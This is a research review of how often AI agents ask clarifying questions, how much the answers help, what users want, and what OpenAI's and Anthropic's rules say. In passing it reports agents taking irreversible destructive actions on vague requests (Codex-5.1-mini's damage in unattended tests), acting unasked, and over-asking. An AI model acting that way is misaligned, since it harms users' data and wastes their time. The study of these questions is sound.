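| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |

On the other two sets, GPT-5.4 asked about 13% of the time, and the other two agents asked at most 2% of the time. DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of its responses on DeepResearch Bench, the only set where any agent acknowledged the missing details more than half the time. When only one kind of detail was removed, no agent asked in more than 9.5% of its responses on any set.

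Scores on the fully vague queries fell by 60 to 65% on ResearchQA, 26 to 53% on ScholarQA-Bench and 40 to 45% on DeepResearch Bench. Part of GPT-5.4's drop may come from its questions, since a reply that only asks a question meets few of the scoring criteria. That can't explain the drops for the other two agents, which hardly ever asked.

The reports remained well sourced, with no significant change in the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them. A user who checks the citations may therefore not notice that the report answers a different question. In one example, the full query asks about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report focused on people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

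Some omissions did no harm. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" in another query, DR Tulu still discussed the right materials, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. It had no need to ask which materials were meant. A good clarification rate for these agents is therefore well below 100%, but given losses this large, it is probably well above 2%.

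"Showed no awareness" describes what the agent wrote, including its visible reasoning. Like Su and Cardie's models, these agents may have been able to recognise a gap they never mentioned.

### Claude Code with real users

The field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which compares how often Claude asks questions with how often users interrupt it, per turn, across about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

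Two comparisons from this study are easy to confuse because both give a ratio of more than two to one. According to the main text, Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Anthropic's summary, as reposted on an investment professionals' forum under the title *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude asks for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupt it.

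The percentages for the second comparison come from a software company's blog post, Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), which reports questions on 16.4% of turns and interruptions on 7.1%. Their ratio, 2.3, fits Anthropic's summary, but the two figures are best treated as approximate because Anthropic's article shows the rates only in a chart.

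These questions cover much more than vague requests. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons why it stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
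| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the 13% share also held for the most complex tasks, Claude would stop because a request was vague in about 2% of those turns (0.13 × 16.4%). This estimate is rough because the 13% covers tasks of every complexity, but it shows how much the headline rate depends on what counts as clarification.

The comparison with interruptions also doesn't show that Claude asks enough. People can correct the result after a turn finishes, which wouldn't count as an interruption. When they did interrupt, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and an earlier question might have prevented some of those interruptions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

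### Why field and benchmark rates differ

The field rate is measured per turn and the benchmark rates per run, so the field rate can look low beside them even when the agent asks more often. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found about four turns per session. If each turn independently had a 16.4% chance of containing a question, about 51% of four-turn sessions would contain at least one (1 − 0.836⁴). Real turns aren't independent, though, and complex tasks may take more of them.

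The mix of tasks also differs. The averages from Huang and colleagues cover only requests they had made incomplete. Claude Code's users send many complete requests, which lower the rate. But their work also gives Claude reasons to stop that the benchmarks mostly lack, such as a missing password or a choice between two reasonable designs.

A real user is usually there to answer. The same later analysis found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in their sessions, so many of Claude's questions probably continue an existing discussion. In the benchmarks, the agent has no user to reply. A model may infer this from the harness's instructions or settings, although neither benchmark varied whether a user was present. Haiku 4.5 still asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code without a user, so the absence of a user can't by itself keep the rate low.

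A product's design can also make asking easier. Ji and colleagues say the Claude Code and Codex harnesses include an explicit tool for asking questions, and Anthropic says that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before editing, may affect how often Claude asks. Claude Code also requires the user to approve each action by default. Ji and colleagues turned off this kind of confirmation, so dangerous commands that would normally have waited for approval ran immediately. Their damage figures therefore apply to agents running unattended.

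Finally, the models differ. Huang and colleagues tested no Claude model, and Ji and colleagues tested only Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. No study has measured the same model in the same harness both with real users and on a benchmark, so nobody knows how much of the difference each of these factors explains.

### What the rates can't show about training

All four studies measured finished models, and none varied the training. Some differences between the models may still reflect training. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and in OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%. With the same tools and framework, DR Tulu asked on 0.2% of the vaguest ResearchQA queries and GPT-5.4 on 18.1%. But each pair of models differs in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, so these gaps can't be traced to rewards.

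The weak response to danger, a rise from 42.0% to 47.1%, also has two possible explanations. Agents trained in disposable environments may learn to ignore danger, because deleting a practice database loses no more reward than any other failure. Or agents may ask mainly when they can name a missing fact, as Ji and colleagues suggest, regardless of how they were rewarded.

Inferring anything about training from a single rate is risky, because the rate also depends on the harness. With the same training, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 3.0% of runs in one harness and 47.3% in another. However, training can itself cause a harness effect. If OpenAI trained Codex-5.1-mini inside Codex, the model may have practised using that harness's question tool and never learned to ask without it. Researchers could test this by adding the same tool to OpenCode. If the model's rate there stayed near 10.5%, the tool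 alone would not explain the gap. If it rose towards 31.8%, they could give the tool to a model that had never trained in Codex, to see whether the tool raises the rate without that practice.

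## How much do the answers to clarifying questions improve the work?

Huang and colleagues could only estimate the value of an answer, because nobody replied to the agents in their tests. Other researchers have given agents a simulated user who replies, and compared the finished work with and without the exchange. Answers help a great deal when the result depends on the missing fact, but agents usually recover only part of the performance they lost without it.

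### Removing facts from a complete request

Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI built *LHAW* from three existing sets of tasks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real code. The researchers kept tasks that agents could complete, or at least half complete, with full instructions. A language model then deleted one or two facts from each task's instructions, such as the file to use or the calculation to perform.

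A deleted fact may not matter, so the researchers ran agents several times on each shortened request and compared the outcomes. They classed a request as critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the runs kept reaching the same correct result. A deletion can also leave a different but complete request. For example, removing the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users, and an agent that lists everyone has made no mistake. The researchers used a judge model to find such cases and discarded them. Of their 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were discarded.

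In the final set of 285 requests, a task counted as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks solved without and with a tool for asking the user questions. The figure in brackets is the share of runs in which the agent used the tool.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 → 78% (73%) | 32 → 39% (48%) | – |
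| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 → 71% (73%) | 29 → 35% (79%) | 79 → 79% (11%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 → 72% (63%) | 32 → 37% (18%) | 69 → 73% (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 → 65% (50%) | 32 → 36% (32%) | 73 → 72% (0%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 → 74% (97%) | 34 → 40% (87%) | 69 → 91% (81%) |

On MCP-Atlas, agents solved an average of 96% of the complete tasks and 44% of the shortened ones. When they could ask questions, they solved 73% of the shortened tasks, recovering 29 of the 52 points lost. Nearly all of this gain came from tasks missing critical facts, where Opus 4.5 went from 14% to 70%. On divergent tasks, it went only from 73% to 77%. The question tool came with a note that the task might be missing critical information, and without that note the agents would probably have asked less and gained less.

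The large gain for GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro is probably overstated. Without the tool, it solved none of the 31 critical tasks and all 69 others, as expected if tasks were classified as critical based on its own runs. Three fresh attempts at tasks it had just failed would raise its score somewhat even without answers. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same critical tasks without asking questions, so the missing facts were not always necessary. The small differences in the table may be noise, since Gemini 3 Flash's score for partial progress on SWE-Bench Pro was 7 points higher with the tool even though it never asked a question.

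Pu and colleagues also measured how efficiently agents asked questions. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions, gaining 0.07 points per question compared with Sonnet 4.5's 0.17. Among runs in which the agent asked questions, a judge model found over-asking in 38% for GPT-5.2, 22% for Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Opus 4.5 and 8 to 12% for the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions, but the judge also found that it asked too little about the critical facts in 21% of the runs in which it asked questions.

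Extra questions helped less as Sonnet 4.5 asked more of them. With no note about the user's time, it asked 186 questions in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, and the answers raised its partial-progress score by 23.3 points. When the researchers described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points. When they described a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11, and the last 80 about 0.03. These results cover one model on one set of tasks, and the last figure is very rough because it rests on a difference of only 2.3 points.

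### A hundred software commissions

Answers improve the work more when the first message leaves out more. In the tasks that Li and colleagues derived from Upwork jobs, the client wants a complete piece of software but has described only part of it. They tested two of the cheaper models with no client contact, after ordinary questioning, and with the complete requirements from the start. The figures are the share of 100 tasks in which the software passed every test.

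| Model | No contact | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The size of the jump depends partly on how the tests work. They run the software through fixed commands, inputs and outputs, and an agent that never speaks to the client may have to guess some of these. A useful program with a differently named command would fail. Missing one requirement also fails the whole task. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on whole tasks rose eightfold when it asked questions, while the share of individual requirements it passed roughly doubled, from 37.5% to 82.7%.

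The other seven models worked only under the ordinary conditions, so nobody knows how much the answers improved their work. In the next table, "Explained" is a model's score for answering questions about the requirements after talking to the client.

| Model | Software passed every test | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
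| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

The two scores rise together, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models. This is weak evidence that good questions produce good software, because a stronger model may be better at both explaining and building. The software scores also have margins of error of about 10 points either way. The link is looser for single requirements. When a model explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86 to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When the explanation was wrong, the software still passed 34 to 68% of the time.

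In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should produce an error, while a valid but empty history should produce empty results. But its program converted every input to a list before checking it, so a malformed empty input became a valid one and produced no error. Each model correctly explained but failed to implement 6 to 8% of all requirements.

More of the shortfall seems to come from questions the agents never asked. They could ask as many as they liked, but when they chose to stop, they had fully drawn out only 34 to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. With complete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% at about 10 cents a task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 67% after asking questions, at more than $5 a task. The margins of error overlap, but writing a full brief may help a client as much as paying for the best model.

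### When the answer arrives

An answer may also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of the shortened requests from *LHAW*, removed the tool for asking, and supplied the missing fact partway through the run. They chose when to supply it based on the number of steps the same model usually needed with the complete request. Here, a goal is what to produce, an input is the data or file to use, and a constraint is a rule such as a date range. The table again gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs.

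| Missing fact | Complete request | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
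| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Gulati and colleagues explain the decay by how much work already depends on the missing fact. They write C for the share of steps so far that depend on it, and propose that

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

If 60% of the steps an agent has taken depend on a guess about a fact, the user's answer about that fact retains at most 40% of its value. A goal affects almost every step, so an agent that learns late that "clean up" meant removing inactive customers has to start again. An agent that learns late which copy of the table to use may only have to rerun its work on the right copy.

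The MCP-Atlas results fit this well. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through the run added 38 points, but by 70% it added nothing. The benefit of supplying information about inputs declined more gradually. Supplying constraints made no difference at any time, but agents solved only 12% of those tasks even with the complete request, so the test could hardly have detected an effect.

On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, learning the goal helped even at 90% of the run. It raised success from 46% to 71%, about two-thirds of the gain from having the complete request. This is probably because an agent can edit its code again, so its early steps don't commit it as firmly as the formula assumes. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the detailed results don't support this. Late answers were clearly better than none on SWE-Bench Pro, and the clearest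 case where they were worse, for inputs on MCP-Atlas, comes from only 28 pairs of model and task.

The advice to settle the goal within the first 10% of a run therefore applies mainly to short tasks with tools. The MCP-Atlas tasks took 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% mark falls after the first or second step. The goal figures also come from only 18 pairs of model and task. On the office tasks, timing had no reliable effect on success, but late answers wasted effort. When the missing fact arrived 90% of the way through the run, about 22% of the earlier steps were ones that an agent with the complete request didn't take.

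When models could choose whether to ask questions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window for asking. For goals, though, the evidence for that window comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and it may not hold for office work.

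Li and colleagues found a stronger reason to ask first. When they let agents ask the client questions while coding as well as beforehand, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. They suggest that agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. The agents may also have started coding too soon and learned less, since they could explain fewer of the requirements afterwards. Either way, the result is evidence against starting the safe part of a job before asking, at least for software built from scratch, where early choices shape the rest of the work.

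### How many questions to allow

Counting questions treats a useful one and a pointless one alike. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, instead charge each question according to how hard it is to read and how little it was worth asking. A judge model rates readability r from 0 to 20 and value v from 0 to 10, and the user-attention cost of a conversation is the sum over its questions of

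1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 carries a penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If the value were only 1, because the user had already given the answer, the penalty would be 2.1. The judge rates the value from the conversation up to the question, without the reply, and rates it high only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. Logins and confirmations that company rules require carry no penalty.

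The researchers compared their burden score for questions with human judgements in two ways. On 80 pairs of questions for each rating, the judge agreed with human annotators 90% of the time about which was more readable and which was better justified, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Two other annotators then compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher burden score more tiring in 75% of their judgements. The value rating alone matched 73.6% of their judgements, while the number of words in the questions matched only 56.7%. People seem to mind pointless questions much more than long ones. But these annotators were reading other people's conversations, so the questions weren't interrupting their own work.

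The main test used eight models in online retail, airline and telecom support, and shopping. The simulated customers began with a general request and gave details only when asked. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues then limited agents to one, two or three questions and compared their results with those of agents that had no limit. The figures for agents that never asked can be calculated from the others.

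| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 36% | 94% | 80% |
| Two | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| One | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| None | 100% | about 72% | 0% |

Agents limited to one question kept 86% of the reward, while agents that asked nothing kept about 72%, so a single question preserves only half of what asking adds. The best limit depends on the user. Questions beyond a limit of three added 1.8 points of reward (out of 100) per unit of the user's attention, about half the average for all questions. That limit is better for someone who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention. Simply telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention they required by only 16%.

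A fixed limit suits some models and tasks better than others. In telecom support, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per conversation and gained 31.9 points over never asking, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. In a separate test of research questions, where the user held between 2 and 20 clues, limits of one to eight questions cut the cost by only 15.6% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. In the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit uncovered only 31% of the customer's unstated requirements. Their main problem was failing to ask the important questions, which a limit can't fix.

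Limits also do not determine which questions an agent asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues had the model check each proposed question against a record of everything the user had said, and drop it if the answer was already there or easy to look up. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the low-value questions and 5% of the high-value ones. Without the record, the check removed both kinds equally. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method did worse under the same limits. On three GPT models, it scored 4.6 points lower than the plain limit for the same demand on attention, and its estimates of a question's value were unrelated to the judge's.

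### When the conversation itself does harm

A clarifying question also spreads the request over several messages, which can make a model's work worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues gave models the same information either all at once or in pieces, with a simulated user who revealed at most one piece per turn. When the information came in pieces, the models' best work was slightly worse and their results were much less reliable. This happened even when an instruction was split into just two pieces. Laban and colleagues accept that revealing so little at a time can seem "unrealistic and adversarial".

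Two 2026 papers repeated the finding. *Found in Conversation* reports that splitting school mathematics problems lowered models' performance by at least 31%, and that additional training recovered 75 to 100% of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* reports a loss in systems that search documents before answering. Some systems did worse as soon as the question was broken into conversational clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. The loss isn't inevitable, since at least one model kept nearly all of its performance.

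These studies compare a conversation with a complete request, which the assistant doesn't have, so they don't show that guessing is better than asking. *MAIGO* (2026) tests a training method for the same problem and follows Laban and colleagues' procedure, in which a model playing the user chooses what to reveal next. The assistant gets the missing information whether or not it asks a good question, so the tests measure how well it combines information from several messages. The results help to explain why answers to clarifying questions recover only part of the quality lost when a request is incomplete.

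The newest models may lose less this way. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement, GPT-6 Astra later explained it incompletely or wrongly 5.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Combining the conversation into one request closed the gap completely for some search systems. After asking its questions, an assistant could likewise write out the full request and work from that.

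### What simulated users leave out

The gains in these studies depend on users knowing the answers. The simulated user in *LHAW* has the original request and the list of deleted facts. Li and colleagues' simulated client starts with the complete requirements, including the final version of any that the real client changed, so it can answer questions the real client may not have settled until much later. In the real Upwork conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first message came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. If users could give a usable answer only 60% of the time, and agents did as well the rest of the time as they did without asking, the average gain on MCP-Atlas would shrink from 29 points to about 17.

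The tests may also give a missing detail more weight than the user would. One office task asks for sky-blue column headings and gives the exact colour code. When that detail is deleted from the request, an agent that chooses green misses a requirement, although some users wouldn't care. A user who did care could look at the spreadsheet and ask for blue. The runs without a tool for asking don't allow this correction, so comparing against them exaggerates the benefit of asking when mistakes are easy to see and fix.

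Immediate replies also remove the delay of waiting for an answer. Neither the success scores nor the penalty for taking up the user's attention depends on how long the agent waits, so a question that delays a report overnight scores no worse than one the user answers in ten seconds.

A study that doesn't check its simulated client's replies may give agents wrong answers and so underestimate the value of accurate ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, a supervisor model sent back 561 of the simulated client's 4,418 draft replies. About 300 of these contained a mistake, and the review corrected about 258 of them.

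The simulated user's script can determine whether a method appears to work. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, reviewing questions against the record raised the reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked for. With the benchmarks' original scripts, the same review lowered the reward by 2.5 points. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues note that nobody knows which kind of simulated user is closer to a real one.

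## What do users want, and what do developers instruct?

Simulated users don't get annoyed or overlook mistakes in finished work, so only studies of real people can show whether users want to be asked. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on web search, in which good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore further and improved their searches, while poor ones hindered them. In another study it cites, questions raised people's trust in a conversational system but could also require more mental effort.

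Their own experiment measured what people do after answering a question. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. The assistant recommended a plan at once to half the participants. It first asked the other half two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and then followed their choices.

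Two of the three replies each person saw contained a planted mistake. One reply recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the instructions required installation within a week. Participants could find every mistake by comparing the roughly 200-word reply with the instructions beside it on the screen.

| Measure | Answered at once | Asked two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
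| "Understood what mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People liked being asked, but they then checked the reply less and accepted more replies, both correct and faulty. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty replies was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 points), so the questions didn't make people worse at telling the two apart. Part of the higher acceptance was probably justified, because the assistant picked options at random when it hadn't asked, and replies that follow the user's own choices are better.

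The experiment fixed the share of faulty replies at two in three for both groups, but a useful question should lower that share. With these acceptance rates, questions would have to cut the share of faulty replies by a quarter to keep the number of accepted mistakes from rising (39/52 = 0.75). On the tool tasks in *LHAW*, asking cut failures by about half. Questions can therefore reduce accepted mistakes when a missing fact is critical, but they could increase them when the user's answer changes little.

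The lower scrutiny mostly affected the topics the assistant had asked about. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of replies with a mistake on one of those topics, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, someone who has chosen to install the lock themselves sees a lock they can install, and may not check the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, but their data can't show which is right. The exchange may make the matter feel settled, or people may look less critically at a paragraph that suits them. They suggest that, in either case, an assistant should check its work more thoroughly on the topics it has asked about.

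### Satisfaction before and after the mistakes come out

Participants rated their satisfaction only before the researchers told them about the mistakes, so the experiment can't show how satisfied they would have been once they had a lock that arrived a week late. But the group that accepted more faulty replies was also more satisfied. A developer who trained on ratings collected before users discovered mistakes could reward questions for making users feel understood, whether or not the work improved. This would be the opposite of the bias that researchers suspect in single-reply labels.

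The experiment also tested questions under favourable conditions. The researchers selected the best of three candidates for each topic, and participants chose between two options instead of writing an answer. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and mostly disagreed that answering took extra effort. Participants who were asked questions also spent about 46 seconds less reading and judging each reply, partly because they checked less. Two quick questions might therefore have saved them time.

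People had to answer the questions to continue, so nobody could ignore them or give up. The decisions also had no real consequences, and none involved an agent changing files. The results don't show how programmers react when a coding agent repeatedly stops to ask questions.

### What OpenAI tells its models

In the Model Spec, its public rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. This is the value-of-information comparison, made without numbers. The assistant should first look for the missing fact in files or on the web, and ask only if it is still uncertain. It should usually attempt the task and mention what would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous. Where possible, it should ask and start work at the same time.

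OpenAI gives worked examples of when the assistant should ask and when it should assume. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, it should ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card wouldn't help her much. If a developer sends code to translate into JavaScript and wants only code back, the assistant should use a code comment to state its assumption about where the code will run, rather than ask.

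The JavaScript example matters for automated use, where another program may read the output and could break if it receives a question. OpenAI concedes that a model reached through its programming interface can't know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The first Spec already distinguished chat from programmatic use. Its default rules, listed in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, include asking clarifying questions "when necessary" and supporting the different needs of the two uses. By the second version, the heading of the rule on questions put stating assumptions first, as the list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows. The new heading fits a shift towards attempting the task, but a heading is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted models to do.

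The rule about questions is only a guideline, which context can override, but the rules about side effects are at the highest level, which neither users nor developers can override. In OpenAI's example, which is almost the same as the customer table, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. When a user's goal is unclear and the assistant can act on the world, it should minimise expected irreversible harm.

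This caution applies even when the user has asked for the risky action. In another example, a user asks the assistant to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotions. The assistant should offer to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the promotions so the user can recover them.

OpenAI also tells models to assume that their actions have real side effects, even when theتask seems to be a simulation or part of training, unless someone tells them otherwise. A training reward that penalizes a deleted database no more than any other failure would work against this rule.

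### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic more strongly favours attempting the task first, at least in its chat apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 2026, which have a section on acting versus clarifying. According to that section, a person who leaves minor details out of a request usually wants a reasonable attempt, "not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user forgot to attach a file. If a tool could supply the information, Claude should use it before asking.

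The wording is unclear about requests that lack something important but can still be carried out, such as "Clean up the customer table." The missing detail isn't minor, since it changes the total in the report, but Claude can produce a table without it. Read literally, the instruction to ask only when the request is unanswerable favours an attempt. The difference from OpenAI is clearest with the Valentine's card. Claude could write a generic card, so under the April prompt it should probably do that first.

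The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes these prompts for its chat apps, but not for Claude Code or its office agent, Cowork. The April section therefore can't be used to explain how often Claude Code asks questions. According to Willison, the section was not in the prompt for Opus 4.6.

The longer instruction is absent from the prompts for newer models, including the June prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and the October and November prompts in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). (These Russian and Indonesian pages give the prompts in English.) They keep a shorter rule, similar to one in the April prompt: Claude should ask at most one question per reply and try to address even an ambiguous request before asking. Anthropic may have trained the longer instruction into the newer models, found it unnecessary, or just wanted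 a shorter prompt. Anthropic gives no reason in the prompts, so the removal isn't evidence that it now wants more questions.

Anthropic has since added an exception. From October, Claude should ask for a child's age and weight when someone asks about a non-prescription medicine for the child and gives neither. The dose depends on the answer, a small error can seriously harm a toddler, and a parent can usually answer in seconds.

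The November prompt also has a rule for people who want help deciding how to vote. If they haven't mentioned their priorities, Claude should give a short, neutral overview and then ask what matters most to them. The overview is useful whatever they reply, so this is another case of doing the safe part first.

| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's chat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude or the OpenAI model can look up the missing fact | Look first | Look first (April) |
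| A minor detail is missing | Usually attempt, and state the assumption | Attempt |
| An answer is possible but would be generic | Ask, as with the Valentine's card | Attempt, then ask |
| An answer is impossible without the missing item | Ask | Ask (April) |
| An action is hard to reverse | Reduce the risk, and confirm if the intent is unclear | No general rule in the November prompt |
| A developer sends an automated task | Avoid asking by default | Not covered |

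Anthropic's column has gaps partly because its source is a chat prompt, which doesn't have to cover everything the company teaches the model in training. The Spec, by contrast, applies to OpenAI's models across its products.

It can also be unclear whether the user wants the agent to act at all. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, an online guide for developers adapted from Anthropic's advice, warns that the model sometimes acts when the user only wanted analysis, for instance by drafting an email nobody requested. It recommends telling the model to report its findings and stop when a user describes a problem or thinks out loud. A user who says "The customer table is full of duplicates" may just be complaining, so an agent following this instruction would count the duplicates without merging them.

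### Do the models follow the rules?

These texts show what the companies want, but OpenAI says in the Spec that its released models don't yet fully follow it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI still called the Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. That month, it also published a test of how well its models comply.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations, each covering one rule. GPT-5 Thinking judged whether the replies followed the rules. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was both the judge and the highest scorer, although the researchers checked the marking guides against human labels.

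The test reveals little about clarifying questions. It has fewer than three conversations per rule on average and leaves out agents that act on files or accounts. It also gives no separate score for asking, so a model could score 89% overall and still ask badly. Guo and Wolfe themselves advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use.

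The damage that OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini did in tests by Ji and colleagues is more relevant, and hard to reconcile with a rule to minimise irreversible harm. But those tests used deliberately vague requests, so they don't show how often the model complies in ordinary use either. A direct test of Anthropic's April section would run Opus 4.7 on the same vague requests with and without that section. The section could plausibly have a large effect, since instructions strongly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour in the experiment by Shaikh and colleagues.

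### The case for attempting first

A draft helps people find out what they want. A sales manager may be unable to define an "inactive customer" when asked, but may immediately notice that a draft list wrongly includes a school that orders only in September. That correction is more useful than a definition would have been, because the manager might not have thought of seasonal buyers until one appeared on the list.

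When mistakes are cheap to repair, attempting first also spares a needless question to everyone whose request the assistant read correctly.

Many preferences may also matter less than a list of possible questions suggests. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the assistant that didn't ask chose randomly between two options for each of three parts of the plan. On average, seven in eight of its replies must have contained at least one option that the participant wouldn't have chosen. Yet participants asked for a change based on preference in only 19% of cases. Most either didn't mind the difference or didn't think it was worth a message, although people spending their own money might have been fussier.

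### The case for asking first

The case for giving users a draft depends on their noticing its faults. In the same experiment, people who got immediate replies accepted 39% of the faulty ones unchanged, even though the text was short and the requirements were beside it. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error that participants could have found by opening the sources. A mistake spread across forty changed files would be much harder to find.

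Wrong work can also look finished. If the assistant deletes inactive customers when the user wanted duplicates merged, Friday's report still shows a plausible total, so the user has no obvious reason to look for the missing customers. By the time someone looks, the billing system may have copied the change. Answering a clarifying question first could take less time than finding out what happened.

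The experiment supports this argument only in part. It shows that people miss mistakes, but those who had answered questions missed them at least as often as those who had not. The planted mistakes also broke requirements that the user had already stated, so asking about preferences would not have prevented them. Asking first helps when the assistant would otherwise make a mistake because it lacks the information it asks for. For other mistakes, the user needs the assistant to check its work.

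### Where the positions differ

Whether users want a question depends partly on how hard a mistake would be to fix, and both companies' rules reflect this. Someone who prefers drafts would still want an assistant to ask before deleting the only copy of a table, but even someone who prefers questions wouldn't want one about the colour of a chart. The harder disagreements are about differences in what users know and whether they are available to answer.

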